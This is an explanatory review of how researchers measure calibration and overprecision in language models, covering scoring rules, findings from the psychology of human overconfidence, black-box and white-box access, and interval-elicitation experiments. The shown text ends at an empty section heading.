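# Black-box and white-box approaches to studying calibration and overprecision in language models

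## What are calibration and overprecision, and what do "black-box" and "white-box" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Many people now use these programs to answer factual questions, but wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as right ones, so it would help to know how likely each answer is to be right. A model's confidence is a number for that likelihood, and calibration is how closely the number matches the actual rate of being right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 70% confidence each, about seventy are right. Overprecision is a more specific fault than poor calibration, and it shows most clearly in estimates of unknown numbers, such as the length of a river or next year's inflation. If a person or a model claims to be 90% sure that each of several ranges contains the true value, but only half of them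 do, the ranges are too narrow and whoever gave them was overprecise.

Researchers study both faults in two ways. In the black-box approach, they question a model and examine only the text it returns. In the white-box approach, they read or change the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Most of the vocabulary is older than language models and comes from weather forecasting and the psychology of judgment, so the definitions start there.

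### Scoring confidence

Calibration has an exact definition, which Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, write as a condition on every confidence level q:

```
P(answer is right | confidence = q) = q
```

Calibration means that among all the answers given with confidence q, a share q is right. Weather forecasters can come close to this. In the rain forecasts that the United States Weather Bureau collected in 1967 and 1968, the forecast chance of rain for the nearest period differed from the observed frequency by about three percentage points on average.

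No finite test can check the condition exactly, because a model may give a confidence of 71.3% only once. The usual workaround is to sort answers into groups of similar confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compare the averages. This gives the expected calibration error, or ECE:

```
ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|
```

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and the last two terms are the share of correct answers and the mean confidence in that group. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

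ECE depends on where the researcher draws the group boundaries, a drawback Geng and colleagues also point out. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 85% confidence, all of them right, and ten at 95%, of which eight are right. With a single group from 80% to 100%, mean confidence is 90% and accuracy is 18 out of 20, also 90%, so ECE is zero. If the group is split at 90%, each half is off by 15 points, so ECE is 0.15. ECE also hides the direction of the error, because its formula uses absolute values. To check for overconfidence on average, researchers subtract accuracy from mean confidence. A positive difference means the model is overconfident.

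A more serious problem is that a useless confidence signal can have a perfect ECE. Suppose a model answers six of ten questions correctly and states 60% confidence every time. Its mean confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is zero, but you can't tell from its confidence which four answers are wrong. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

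The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome o, where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

```
Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i (p_i − o_i)²
```

Lower is better. Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts. Write a_b for the accuracy in group b, p_b for the confidence in that group, and a for the accuracy overall:

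```
Brier       = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (p_b − a_b)²
resolution  = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (a_b − a)²
uncertainty = a × (1 − a)
```

The split is exact when all answers in a group carry the same confidence. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is large when the confidence levels separate the answers into groups with very different accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers were right, so changing the stated confidence doesn't affect it.

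Another model might get the same six questions right as the model that always states 60%, but vary its stated confidence. It states 90% on five questions and gets all of them right, and it states 20% on the other five and gets one right.

| | Always 60% | 90% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.005 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.085 |
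| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.92 |

The model with the constant answer has the better ECE but does much worse on any measure that a user would care about. Calibration is also the easier of the two properties to repair afterwards. A researcher who knows that a model's "95%" answers are correct only 80% of the time can relabel them as 80%, which lowers ECE. Relabelling that keeps the order of the confidences leaves AUROC unchanged.

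### Three kinds of overconfidence

People use "overconfidence" for several errors that need not occur together. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three of them and illustrates each with a quiz. A student who believes she got five of ten questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. If she guesses that her score is the best in the class and half the class did better, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision is too much certainty in an estimate, whatever the estimate is. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below 5, and twenty of them scored above 5, the students were overprecise, even though those twenty underestimated their scores.

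A person who is unsure of a quantity has a probability distribution over its possible values. Overestimation concerns where the centre of that distribution lies relative to the truth, while overprecision means that the distribution has a lower variance than the person's knowledge justifies. In the literature that Moore and Healy searched, about 64% of the empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 5% overplacement and 31% overprecision.

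These errors respond differently to difficulty. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but rank themselves too low against others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people are vain. Someone who expected to score 5 out of 10 but scored 2 has only a rough sense of how they did. A sensible estimate falls between that sense and the original expectation, so on average it is too high. After an easy quiz, the same reasoning produces an estimate that is too low. Overprecision does not reverse like this. In the studies they reviewed, different ways of asking changed its size but did not turn it into underprecision.

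Moore and Healy's most useful point for the study of language models is that asking for confidence in single answers mixes overestimation with overprecision. About 74% of the studies of overestimation did this. One well-known item asks whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and the participant then gives a probability of having answered correctly. A participant who is too sure of "liqueur" is both overestimating her performance and too certain of her belief, and the data can't separate the two. To separate them, a researcher needs a task in which someone can be too sure of having done badly. Most work on confidence in language models has used the single-answer design. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), which applies the psychologists' range method to language models, describes the earlier work as mainly about overestimation. If Moore and Healy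 are right, that work measured a mixture of overestimation and overprecision.

### What people do when asked for ranges

The range method goes back to Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa at Harvard, who called it direct fractile assessment in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (drafted in 1969 and published in 1982). For each unknown quantity, a student first gives a value that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The student then gives a lower and an upper value, with a 25% chance of the truth lying beyond each, and finally two extreme values, with a 1% chance of the truth lying beyond each. The middle pair encloses a 50% range and the extreme pair encloses a 98% range. In two of their groups, before any training, only 33% of the true values fell inside the 50% ranges, and 39% fell outside the 98% ranges, where 2% should have. The students then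 saw their results and were urged to widen their extreme values. On new questions, 44% of the true values fell inside the 50% ranges and 23% fell outside the 98% ranges, still more than ten times the expected 2%.

Later studies, most of which used 90% ranges, had similar results. According to Moore and Healy's summary, such ranges contain the truth less than half the time. People might set widths erratically, making some ranges too wide and others too narrow, or they might make their ranges consistently too narrow. Erratic widths lower the hit rate even when the average width is right, because the ranges that are too wide gain fewer hits than the ranges that are too narrow lose. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found some erratic variation but concluded that systematic narrowness was the main cause. Some ranges were only 40% as wide as good calibration would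 have required. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% range at 40% of its proper width contains the truth 49% of the time, which is consistent with the other findings.

The ranges people give may not accurately reflect what they believe. Asking for an 80% range should be equivalent to asking for two separate limits, one that the person is 90% sure is below the truth and one that they are 90% sure is above it. Yet *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) recounts that Soll and Klayman found less overconfidence when people gave separate limits. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite a study in which single 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, compared with 57% for ranges formed from two limits. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* also describes a 2005 experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in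 which participants gave 90% ranges and then estimated how many of them would contain the truth. Their estimates were far lower than 90%, for example 50%, and much closer to the share that actually did.

Uriel Haran, in a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that changing the question reduces overprecision and sometimes removes it. In Haran's method, called SPIES (subjective probability interval estimates), the person sees the whole span of possible values, divided into sections, and gives each section a probability. The researcher then builds the range from these probabilities.

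The form of the question cannot be the full explanation, though. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues studied people's full distributions and found them too concentrated as well. Their participants matched the natural scatter of the quantity fairly well but left out their own ignorance of where the distribution lay. They were aware of that ignorance but did not know how to turn it into extra width. This may also explain why distributions were not too narrow in *Wide of the Mark*, whose participants judged chance events with known odds and so had no such ignorance to leave out. It does not explain why their distributions were too wide instead of correct.

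A person may give a narrow range because their belief is narrow or because they translate their belief poorly into a range. The same is true of a language model, which is a good reason to look inside one.

### Scoring ranges

The basic measure for a set of ranges is coverage, or hit rate, which is the share of questions whose true answer lies inside the range. If someone gives ten 90% ranges and six contain the truth, coverage is 60%, 30 points below the claimed 90%. A perfectly calibrated person would score six or fewer only about 1.3% of the time, so the result is decent evidence of overprecision. But ten questions is a small sample, and the person's long-run coverage could still be anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

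Coverage doesn't measure how informative the ranges are. Someone could get exactly 90% coverage by giving nine ranges from minus a trillion to plus a trillion and a tenth that is narrow and wrong. The problem also arises when people answer honestly. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for ranges about the IT industry and about the university, so that each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. Experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowered it. These effects cancelled out, so the experts' coverage was no better than the novices', even though their ranges were more informative.

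The interval score, or Winkler score, takes in width and misses together. For a range from l to u with a claimed confidence of 1 − α:

```
interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the truth)
```

The distance is zero when the truth lies inside the range. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the range misses adds 20 to the score. Take the range 80 to 120 and a true value of 130. The width is 40 and the miss is 10, so the score is 40 + 20 × 10 = 240. The wider range 60 to 140 contains the truth and scores only its width, 80. If the true value were 100, both ranges would contain it and the narrower one would score better, with 40 against 80. On average, ranges score best when they leave exactly 5% of the probability beyond each end, so deliberately widening or narrowing them doesn't help. Because the score is in the units of the question,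 one question about national budgets can outweigh a hundred about vaccine doses unless the researcher rescales the answers first.

Coverage that is too low has a mechanical remedy, conformal correction, which works without any theory of why the ranges are narrow. The researcher sets aside n questions with known answers y, collects a range for each, and computes how far each answer lies outside its range. This number is negative if the answer lies inside:

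```
s_i = max(l_i − y_i, y_i − u_i)
q   = the k-th smallest s_i, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up
corrected range = [l − q, u + q]
```

With 99 held-out questions and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest value. If q is 25, the range 80 to 120 becomes 55 to 145. Corrected ranges for new questions contain the truth at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new and held-out questions are as alike as if they came from one shuffled pile. This guarantee doesn't apply to any particular question. This simple form of the correction widens every range by the same amount, so it doesn't help identify which questions need wide ranges. A common refinement scales the widening to the width of the original range.

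### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, or short strings of digits. It first turns each token of the question into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then updates the vector at every position in the text, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and token is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the end of the text to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate decoding rule picks the next token. It may always take the most likely token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

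Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, therefore distinguish uncertainty in the token probabilities from the variation that decoding adds. If nearly all the probability sits on one token, the model has little uncertainty about its next step. If the probability is spread thinly over many tokens, it has a lot. But this is uncertainty about a token, and most questions have answers several tokens long. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities along the way, or in logarithms the sum, in the notation of Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*:

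```
log P(y | x) = Σ_j log P(y_j | y_1 … y_(j−1), x)
```

If a model writes 130 as "13" and then "0", with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Long answers get low probabilities just because they are long, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. An answer's probability is also split among its different wordings.

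A single reply is one draw from the set of replies a model could give. Asking the same question many times, with random decoding, gives an estimate of the model's answer distribution, which is the spread of answers it would give. When someone asks for a 90% range instead, the model generates the range token by token, like any other text. The stated range, such as "80 to 120", need not match the spread of answers the model would give if asked repeatedly for a single number.

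### Levels of access, and a dispute over their names

How much of this process a researcher can observe depends on access. Each level below includes everything above it.

| Access | What the researcher gets | Typical use | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Replies to any prompt, any number of times | Asking for a confidence or a range; checking whether repeated answers agree | Black-box |
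| Token probabilities | The probabilities of the output tokens | Computing the probability of an answer | Grey-box |
| Hidden states | The vectors at each layer and token | Training a probe, a small predictor that takes a hidden state as input | White-box |
| Intervention | The power to change hidden states or weights | Testing what a change does to the answer or the stated confidence | White-box |

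Reading a model's hidden states and intervening on them are both called white-box methods, but they support different conclusions. If a probe can predict from a hidden state whether an answer is right, that state contains information about correctness, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the output changes.

Other authors define these terms differently, which can easily mislead someone reading several papers. They disagree mainly about token probabilities. Geng and colleagues and Ou and colleagues use only two categories and count token probabilities as white-box. So do Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) in *UQLM*, a software package for estimating confidence, whose "white-box" scorers need token probabilities but no deeper access to the model. Kang and colleagues use three categories and put token probabilities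 in the middle one, "gray-box".

Papers disagree about whether the method P(True) is black-box or white-box. The model answers a question, the researcher asks it whether that answer is true or false, and the probability of the token "True" serves as the confidence. Kang et al. list P(True) as black-box, presumably because the researcher only has to ask. Ou et al. and Bouchard et al. list it as white-box, because the confidence is a token probability.

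The terms have different meanings again in writing on audits and investigations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, allows grey-box access to include some inner activations. It reserves "white-box" for full access to weights, activations and gradients, plus the ability to train the model further. By that definition, some research on hidden states is only grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and tool-use records that a company holds when it deploys another firm's model.

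The two-way split makes sense for someone choosing a tool, who mainly needs to know whether it will run on a commercial model that returns only text. It suits the study of overprecision less well, because a researcher who wants to know where a too-narrow range comes from needs the hidden states. Token probabilities are the end product of the model's computation and don't show how the model arrived at them. It is therefore useful to keep a separate name, "grey-box", for methods that use token probabilities but not hidden states, such as P(True).

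"Black-box" and "white-box" describe methods, not models. A researcher can apply a black-box method to a model with public weights, using only the text, and then apply a white-box method by probing the same model's hidden states on the same questions. A fair comparison of the two approaches requires using the same model and questions for both.

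## What can a model's answers alone reveal about its confidence?

With access to text alone, a researcher can ask a model how confident it is, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model to check its own answer. A researcher can also use an open model's probabilities in place of the closed model's. Dozens of methods build on these ideas. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 of them under the same conditions. The better ones are good at flagging answers that are likely to be wrong, but they don't show why a model states high confidence in a wrong answer.

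### Asking for a number or a phrase

Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. The usual prompt requests an answer followed by a number from 0 to 100, so the method takes only one query. It works only if the model's uncertainty about the answer influences the number it writes, and often that influence is slight. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found mean stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, though the gap depended on the task. Some replies contained no confidence that a program could extract. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the number also changes with the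 wording of the request.

Good calibration on one test can be misleading. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset, once without options and once with the right answer shuffled among three wrong ones. Without options, GPT-4o, now an old model, was right 35% of the time and its ECE was 0.450. With options, it was right 73% of the time and its ECE fell to 0.037. The ECE fell mostly because the questions became easier, while GPT-4o's stated confidence changed little. Its mean confidence without options was about 80%, if nearly all the error was overconfidence. With options, it must have been between about 70% and 77%, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

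A better prompt can help a model state its confidence more accurately. When Chhikara asked a model who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence. The correct answer is Michio Sugeno. A method called VPD (verbalized probability distribution) instead prompts the model for several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%. The reply might be Hinton 55%, Sugeno 20%, Yann LeCun 5% and none of these 20%. This still takes one query, but the model has to generate the alternatives before it assigns a probability to Hinton.

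A model can also express its confidence in phrases instead of numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its earlier answer and ten phrases to choose from, each with a probability range, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Without such a list, the researcher has to convert any hedges in the answer into numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 50,000 human ratings of hedged sentences and trained a small model to do the conversion. They kept only about a quarter of the ratings, those close to the average of their most reliable raters, so their scale reflects less variation than there is in how people read hedges. They acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

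On SimpleQA, the hedges in Claude Sonnet 4's ordinary answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.62. When it was prompted to hedge if unsure, AUROC rose to 0.82 and ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its stated numerical confidence was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.49. GPT-5's hedges were close to guessing even on request (0.53), but its stated numerical confidence reached 0.72. So a poor result with one format doesn't show that a model has no usable information about its own reliability.

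### Sampling repeatedly and counting agreement

With sampling agreement, researchers sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they vary, so the model doesn't have to describe its confidence. They assume that a model without the relevant knowledge will give scattered answers.

Suppose ten samples on the award question give Hinton six times, Sugeno three times and LeCun once. The wording will differ between replies, so a program first has to group answers that mean the same thing. A common tool is a natural language inference model, a smaller model that judges whether one sentence implies another. Two answers go into one group if each implies the other. The researcher can then take the share of the largest group, or compute the entropy over all the groups, which researchers call semantic entropy:

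```
agreement on Hinton = 6/10 = 0.6

semantic entropy    = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1)
                    ≈ 0.90
```

Entropy is 0 when all ten answers match and ln 10, about 2.30, when all ten differ. It also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the four answers other than Hinton had named four different people, agreement would still be 0.6 but entropy would rise to 1.23. Exact agreement is a crude measure for numerical answers, because 130 and 131 count as different.

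Here the most common answer is wrong, but a confidence of 60% is a better warning than 93%. This method takes ten queries instead of one, plus up to 90 comparisons by the smaller model if it checks every pair in both directions. Using fewer samples takes less computation but is more likely to miss the model's uncertainty. If a model gives some answer 80% of the time, five samples will all agree on it about 33% of the time, and ten samples about 11% of the time.

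More samples don't help when a model repeats the same mistake. If all ten had said Hinton, agreement would be perfect and the answer still wrong. This is most likely with widespread misconceptions, which the dataset TruthfulQA collects. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, measured semantic entropy on GPT-4 and got an AUROC of 0.50 on TruthfulQA, which is no better than chance, compared with 0.66 on biomedical questions. Samples can also vary for reasons unrelated to error, when a question is ambiguous or has several right answers.

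### Asking the model to judge its own answer

A researcher can show the model the question and its answer in a second query and ask whether the answer is right. P(True) is the grey-box form of this method. A version that needs only text offers the replies "correct", "incorrect" and "not sure", scored 1, 0 and 0.5. BSDetector gives this score a weight of 0.3 and sampling agreement a weight of 0.7. The method takes one extra query per answer. It relies on the model being able to recognize a mistake it has just made and judging its own answers as it would judge anyone else's.

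The last part of that assumption is wrong for many models. Chat systems mark each stretch of text as coming from either the user or the assistant, which is the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer in the assistant's text or in the user's and asked for confidence in it. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and repeated the test on GPT-5.2. Confidence was higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, whichever way they asked:

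| How they asked | Extra confidence in "own" answer, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, "own" answer (open models) | ECE, user's answer (open models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Seven-phrase scale | 26.8 points | 22.2 points | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With percentages, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen model but under 2 points for the larger Llama model.

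The researchers asked the model for its confidence in each of the four options, using a separate conversation for each. Exactly one option is right, so the four confidences should add up to about 100%, and a higher total indicates overconfidence even without an answer key. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they appeared as the user's, it ranged from about 135% to 243%.

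Some of the excess may be reasonable. Someone who usually gets such questions right has a reason to trust an answer because they gave it, and each of the four conversations gave the model that reason to trust a different option. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that a model implicitly trusts whatever it has generated. But at least three of the four "own" answers were planted, and the extra confidence went to wrong options as well as right ones.

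The experiment's two prompts also differed in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the position of the answer may not explain the whole effect. The scores came from token probabilities, so the experiment was grey-box, though anyone could repeat it with text alone. The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, and this did improve calibration. However, almost anything that lowers confidence will improve the calibration of a badly overconfident model. The researchers didn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the method also helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

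The method DiNCo corrects for totals above 100% directly. It asks for confidence in the answer and in its rivals, then divides by the total. If a model gives Hinton 90%, Sugeno 60% and LeCun 30%, the corrected confidence in Hinton is 90/180, or 50%. (The full method also adjusts for rivals that overlap and averages the result with sampling agreement.)

### Using an open model as a stand-in

When a closed model's token probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can give the question and the closed model's answer to an open model, the proxy, and read the probability that the proxy assigns to the answer. The closed model has to answer only once. The method assumes that the same questions are hard for both models. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) found that a proxy's probabilities predicted a model's errors better than the model's own stated confidence did.

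Cui and colleagues trained a proxy model to imitate its target, GPT-4. They collected about 1,000 GPT-4 responses, ten for each of 100 prompts, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to produce similar ones. During training, a second network classified responses as real or imitated, and training stopped when it could no longer distinguish them. On TruthfulQA, the proxy's token scores separated GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.66 for the best repeated-sampling method they tried.

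But the same small model without any imitation training scored 0.778, and its ECE was slightly better (0.064 against 0.069). Nearly all the benefit came from using a different model rather than from training it to imitate GPT-4. The proxy's confidence is useful for catching errors, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4's own confidence, because low proxy confidence may only reflect what is difficult for a small model.

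Unadapted proxies can also be poorly calibrated because they generate text differently from their targets, according to earlier work reported in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024). A proxy may give a correct answer a low probability because it would have phrased the answer differently. Using a proxy to explain a target's answer is even riskier. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared eleven models and found that models which agree on an answer often disagree on which parts of the input led to it.

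### Which methods work best

Wang and Zhang's benchmark covers four methods that ask for confidence, eleven based on sampling, three that examine the model's reasoning, two in which several copies of a model debate or deliberate, and four hybrids, but no proxies. It tests Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on open questions from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and CoQA (questions within a conversation), and on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Each test uses 500 questions, and methods that sample repeatedly mostly use five samples. The table shows averages over the models for a selection of methods; a dash means the method wasn't tested there.

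| Method | Open questions: AUROC | Open questions: ECE | Multiple choice: AUROC | Multiple choice: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, one query | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| VPD, one query | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| VPD, five samples combined | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SelfCheckGPT (sampling) | 0.78 | 0.15 | – | – |
| PathWeight (reasoning) | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
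| Collab (deliberation) | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| DiNCo (hybrid) | 0.82 | 0.13 | – | – |
| SteerConf (hybrid) | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| T3 (reasoning) | – | – | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| UF (hybrid) | – | – | 0.86 | 0.12 |

On open questions, SteerConf and sampled VPD effectively tied for the highest AUROC, with SteerConf ahead by about 0.001. SteerConf repeats each question under prompts that range from very cautious to very confident, and assigns high confidence only if both the answer and the stated confidence stay consistent. Sampled VPD had the best calibration. Single-query VPD did slightly better than semantic entropy with a fifth as many queries.

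On multiple-choice questions, T3 and UF ranked best because they use the known options. T3 has the model write an argument for every option before it assigns probabilities. UF combines the spread of sampled answers with a test of how firmly the model sticks to an option when the text of that option changes to "all other options are wrong".

The calibration figures for pure sampling methods deserve less weight than their AUROC. Many of these methods produce a score with no natural scale, and Wang and Zhang used 50 extra questions per dataset for tuning steps such as converting scores into confidences.

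No method was best in every case, largely because models' confidence is too high on some questions and too low on others. Combining several samples tends to lower confidence, since any disagreement counts against the answer, so it helps when a model is overconfident. Qwen3-4B got only about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions right, and combining five of its stated confidence scores cut its ECE from 0.64 to 0.32. GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time on CoQA and was already well calibrated, so the same step raised its ECE from 0.01 to 0.11. SteerConf raised it to 0.44, probably because GPT-5-mini lowered its confidence too much in response to the most cautious prompt. A researcher therefore can't choose the best-calibrated method without knowing roughly how overconfident the model is on the questions being studied, and measuring that requires questions with known answers.

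### A wrong belief or a habit of speech

A model may state 95% confidence in a wrong answer for at least two reasons. Its internal processing may strongly favor that answer, which is the closest thing a model has to a wrong belief. Or training may have made it usual to write a high number after an answer, regardless of what the processing favors. Wang and Zhang acknowledge the second possibility, warning that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication. Better reporting would correct such a habit but not a wrong belief, which requires better knowledge.

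Combining methods can sometimes help show whether a stated confidence reflects a belief or a habit. If ten samples give seven different answers, each with "95%", a habit is the better explanation, because no single belief fits all those answers. The own-answer effect also suggests that the number isn't purely a belief about the answer, since the number changes when the question and answer do not. But if all ten samples give the same wrong answer at 95%, the model may be accurately reporting a firm belief, or it may write 95% after every answer. Checking its confidence on other questions would reveal a general habit, but not whether that habit produced this number.

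A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to stand by an answer more than the probability that the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models stated their confidence and then chose whether to commit to an answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This held for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

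To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to know whether the model carried information about its likely error when it wrote the high number. The researcher can't determine this from the model's text, but might be able to from its hidden states. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports internal evidence for a default bias towards high stated confidence.

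## How is overprecision measured by asking a model for ranges?

A range and a confidence level together make one claim, such as "90% sure that the river is between 900 and 1,300 km long". A researcher can set the confidence level and ask the model for a range, or set the width of the range and ask the model how confident it is that the range contains the truth. If all the answers came from one consistent belief, both designs would show the same amount of overprecision.

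The psychology paper *Subjective probability intervals* reports two experiments in which participants were overconfident when they produced ranges, but hardly at all when they judged the probability that the same ranges contained the truth. Its tentative explanation is that people recall a small sample of cases and treat it as representative. The share of a small sample that falls inside a given range matches the true share on average, but the sample usually has less spread than the full set of cases. For example, if someone remembers four similar rivers and gives the shortest and longest lengths as a range, a fifth river of the same kind will fall inside it only 60% of the time.

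Researchers therefore can't assume that a result from one design carries over to the other. Most work on language models uses the first design.

### Imposing the confidence level

Bahaj and colleagues applied this design to language models in April 2025. They argue that models learn to follow instructions rather than examine themselves, so specifying a confidence level should work better than asking the model to state one. This only partly avoids the need for self-examination, because a model can't choose a suitable width for its range without some indication of how uncertain it is.

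Bahaj and colleagues took questions from FinQA (3,262 questions about companies' financial reports), two sets of medical exam questions (2,058) and MMLU (1,606). They kept only questions whose answer was a plain number, and removed the options from multiple-choice questions. One question, for example, was how many doses of the oral typhoid vaccine Ty21a doctors recommend (the expected answer is 3). They asked the model for a lower and an upper bound at a confidence level of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95%, and reminded it to set the bounds further apart when it was less sure. They put each question to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both now old, five times at each level, with and without a request to reason step by step.

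| Questions | Model | Prompt | Hit rate, 95% ranges | Hit rate, 60% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | GPT-3.5-turbo | Plain | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| FinQA | GPT-3.5-turbo | Step by step | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| FinQA | GPT-4o-mini | Plain | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| FinQA | GPT-4o-mini | Step by step | 21.5% | 19.8% |
| Medical | GPT-3.5-turbo | Plain | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| Medical | GPT-3.5-turbo | Step by step | 48.5% | 48.7% |
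| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | Plain | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | Step by step | 68.5% | 66.9% |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5-turbo | Plain | 59.4% | 60.0% |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5-turbo | Step by step | 57.7% | 58.7% |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | Plain | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | Step by step | 79.6% | 81.2% |

The 95% ranges contained the truth far less than 95% of the time, so both models were overprecise at that level. But the hit rate hardly depended on the confidence level, changing by at most about four points between the 60% and 95% levels. In most rows it was slightly lower at 95%. Alpert and Raiffa's untrained students were also overprecise, but their hit rate rose from 33% for 50% ranges to 61% for 98% ranges.

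A hit rate that stays about the same at every imposed confidence level can't match all of them. With step-by-step reasoning on MMLU, GPT-4o-mini's ranges were too narrow at the 95% level (79.6% hits) and too wide at the 60% level (81.2% hits). Its hit rate averaged 80.5% across the five imposed levels, which average 79%, so the averages alone make it look well calibrated. With a plain prompt on the medical questions, its hit rate at the 60% level was 60.4%, but this isn't evidence of good calibration because its hit rate was about 60% at every level.

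The excess at the 60% level is weaker evidence of poor calibration than the shortfall at the 95% level. If a model can answer 80% of the questions exactly, it can give each of those answers as a range of zero width, and its hit rate will be at least 80% at any confidence level. It could reach 60% only by giving wrong ranges for some questions it can answer exactly. No similar explanation accounts for a hit rate of 80% at the 95% level.

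### Weak points in the experiment

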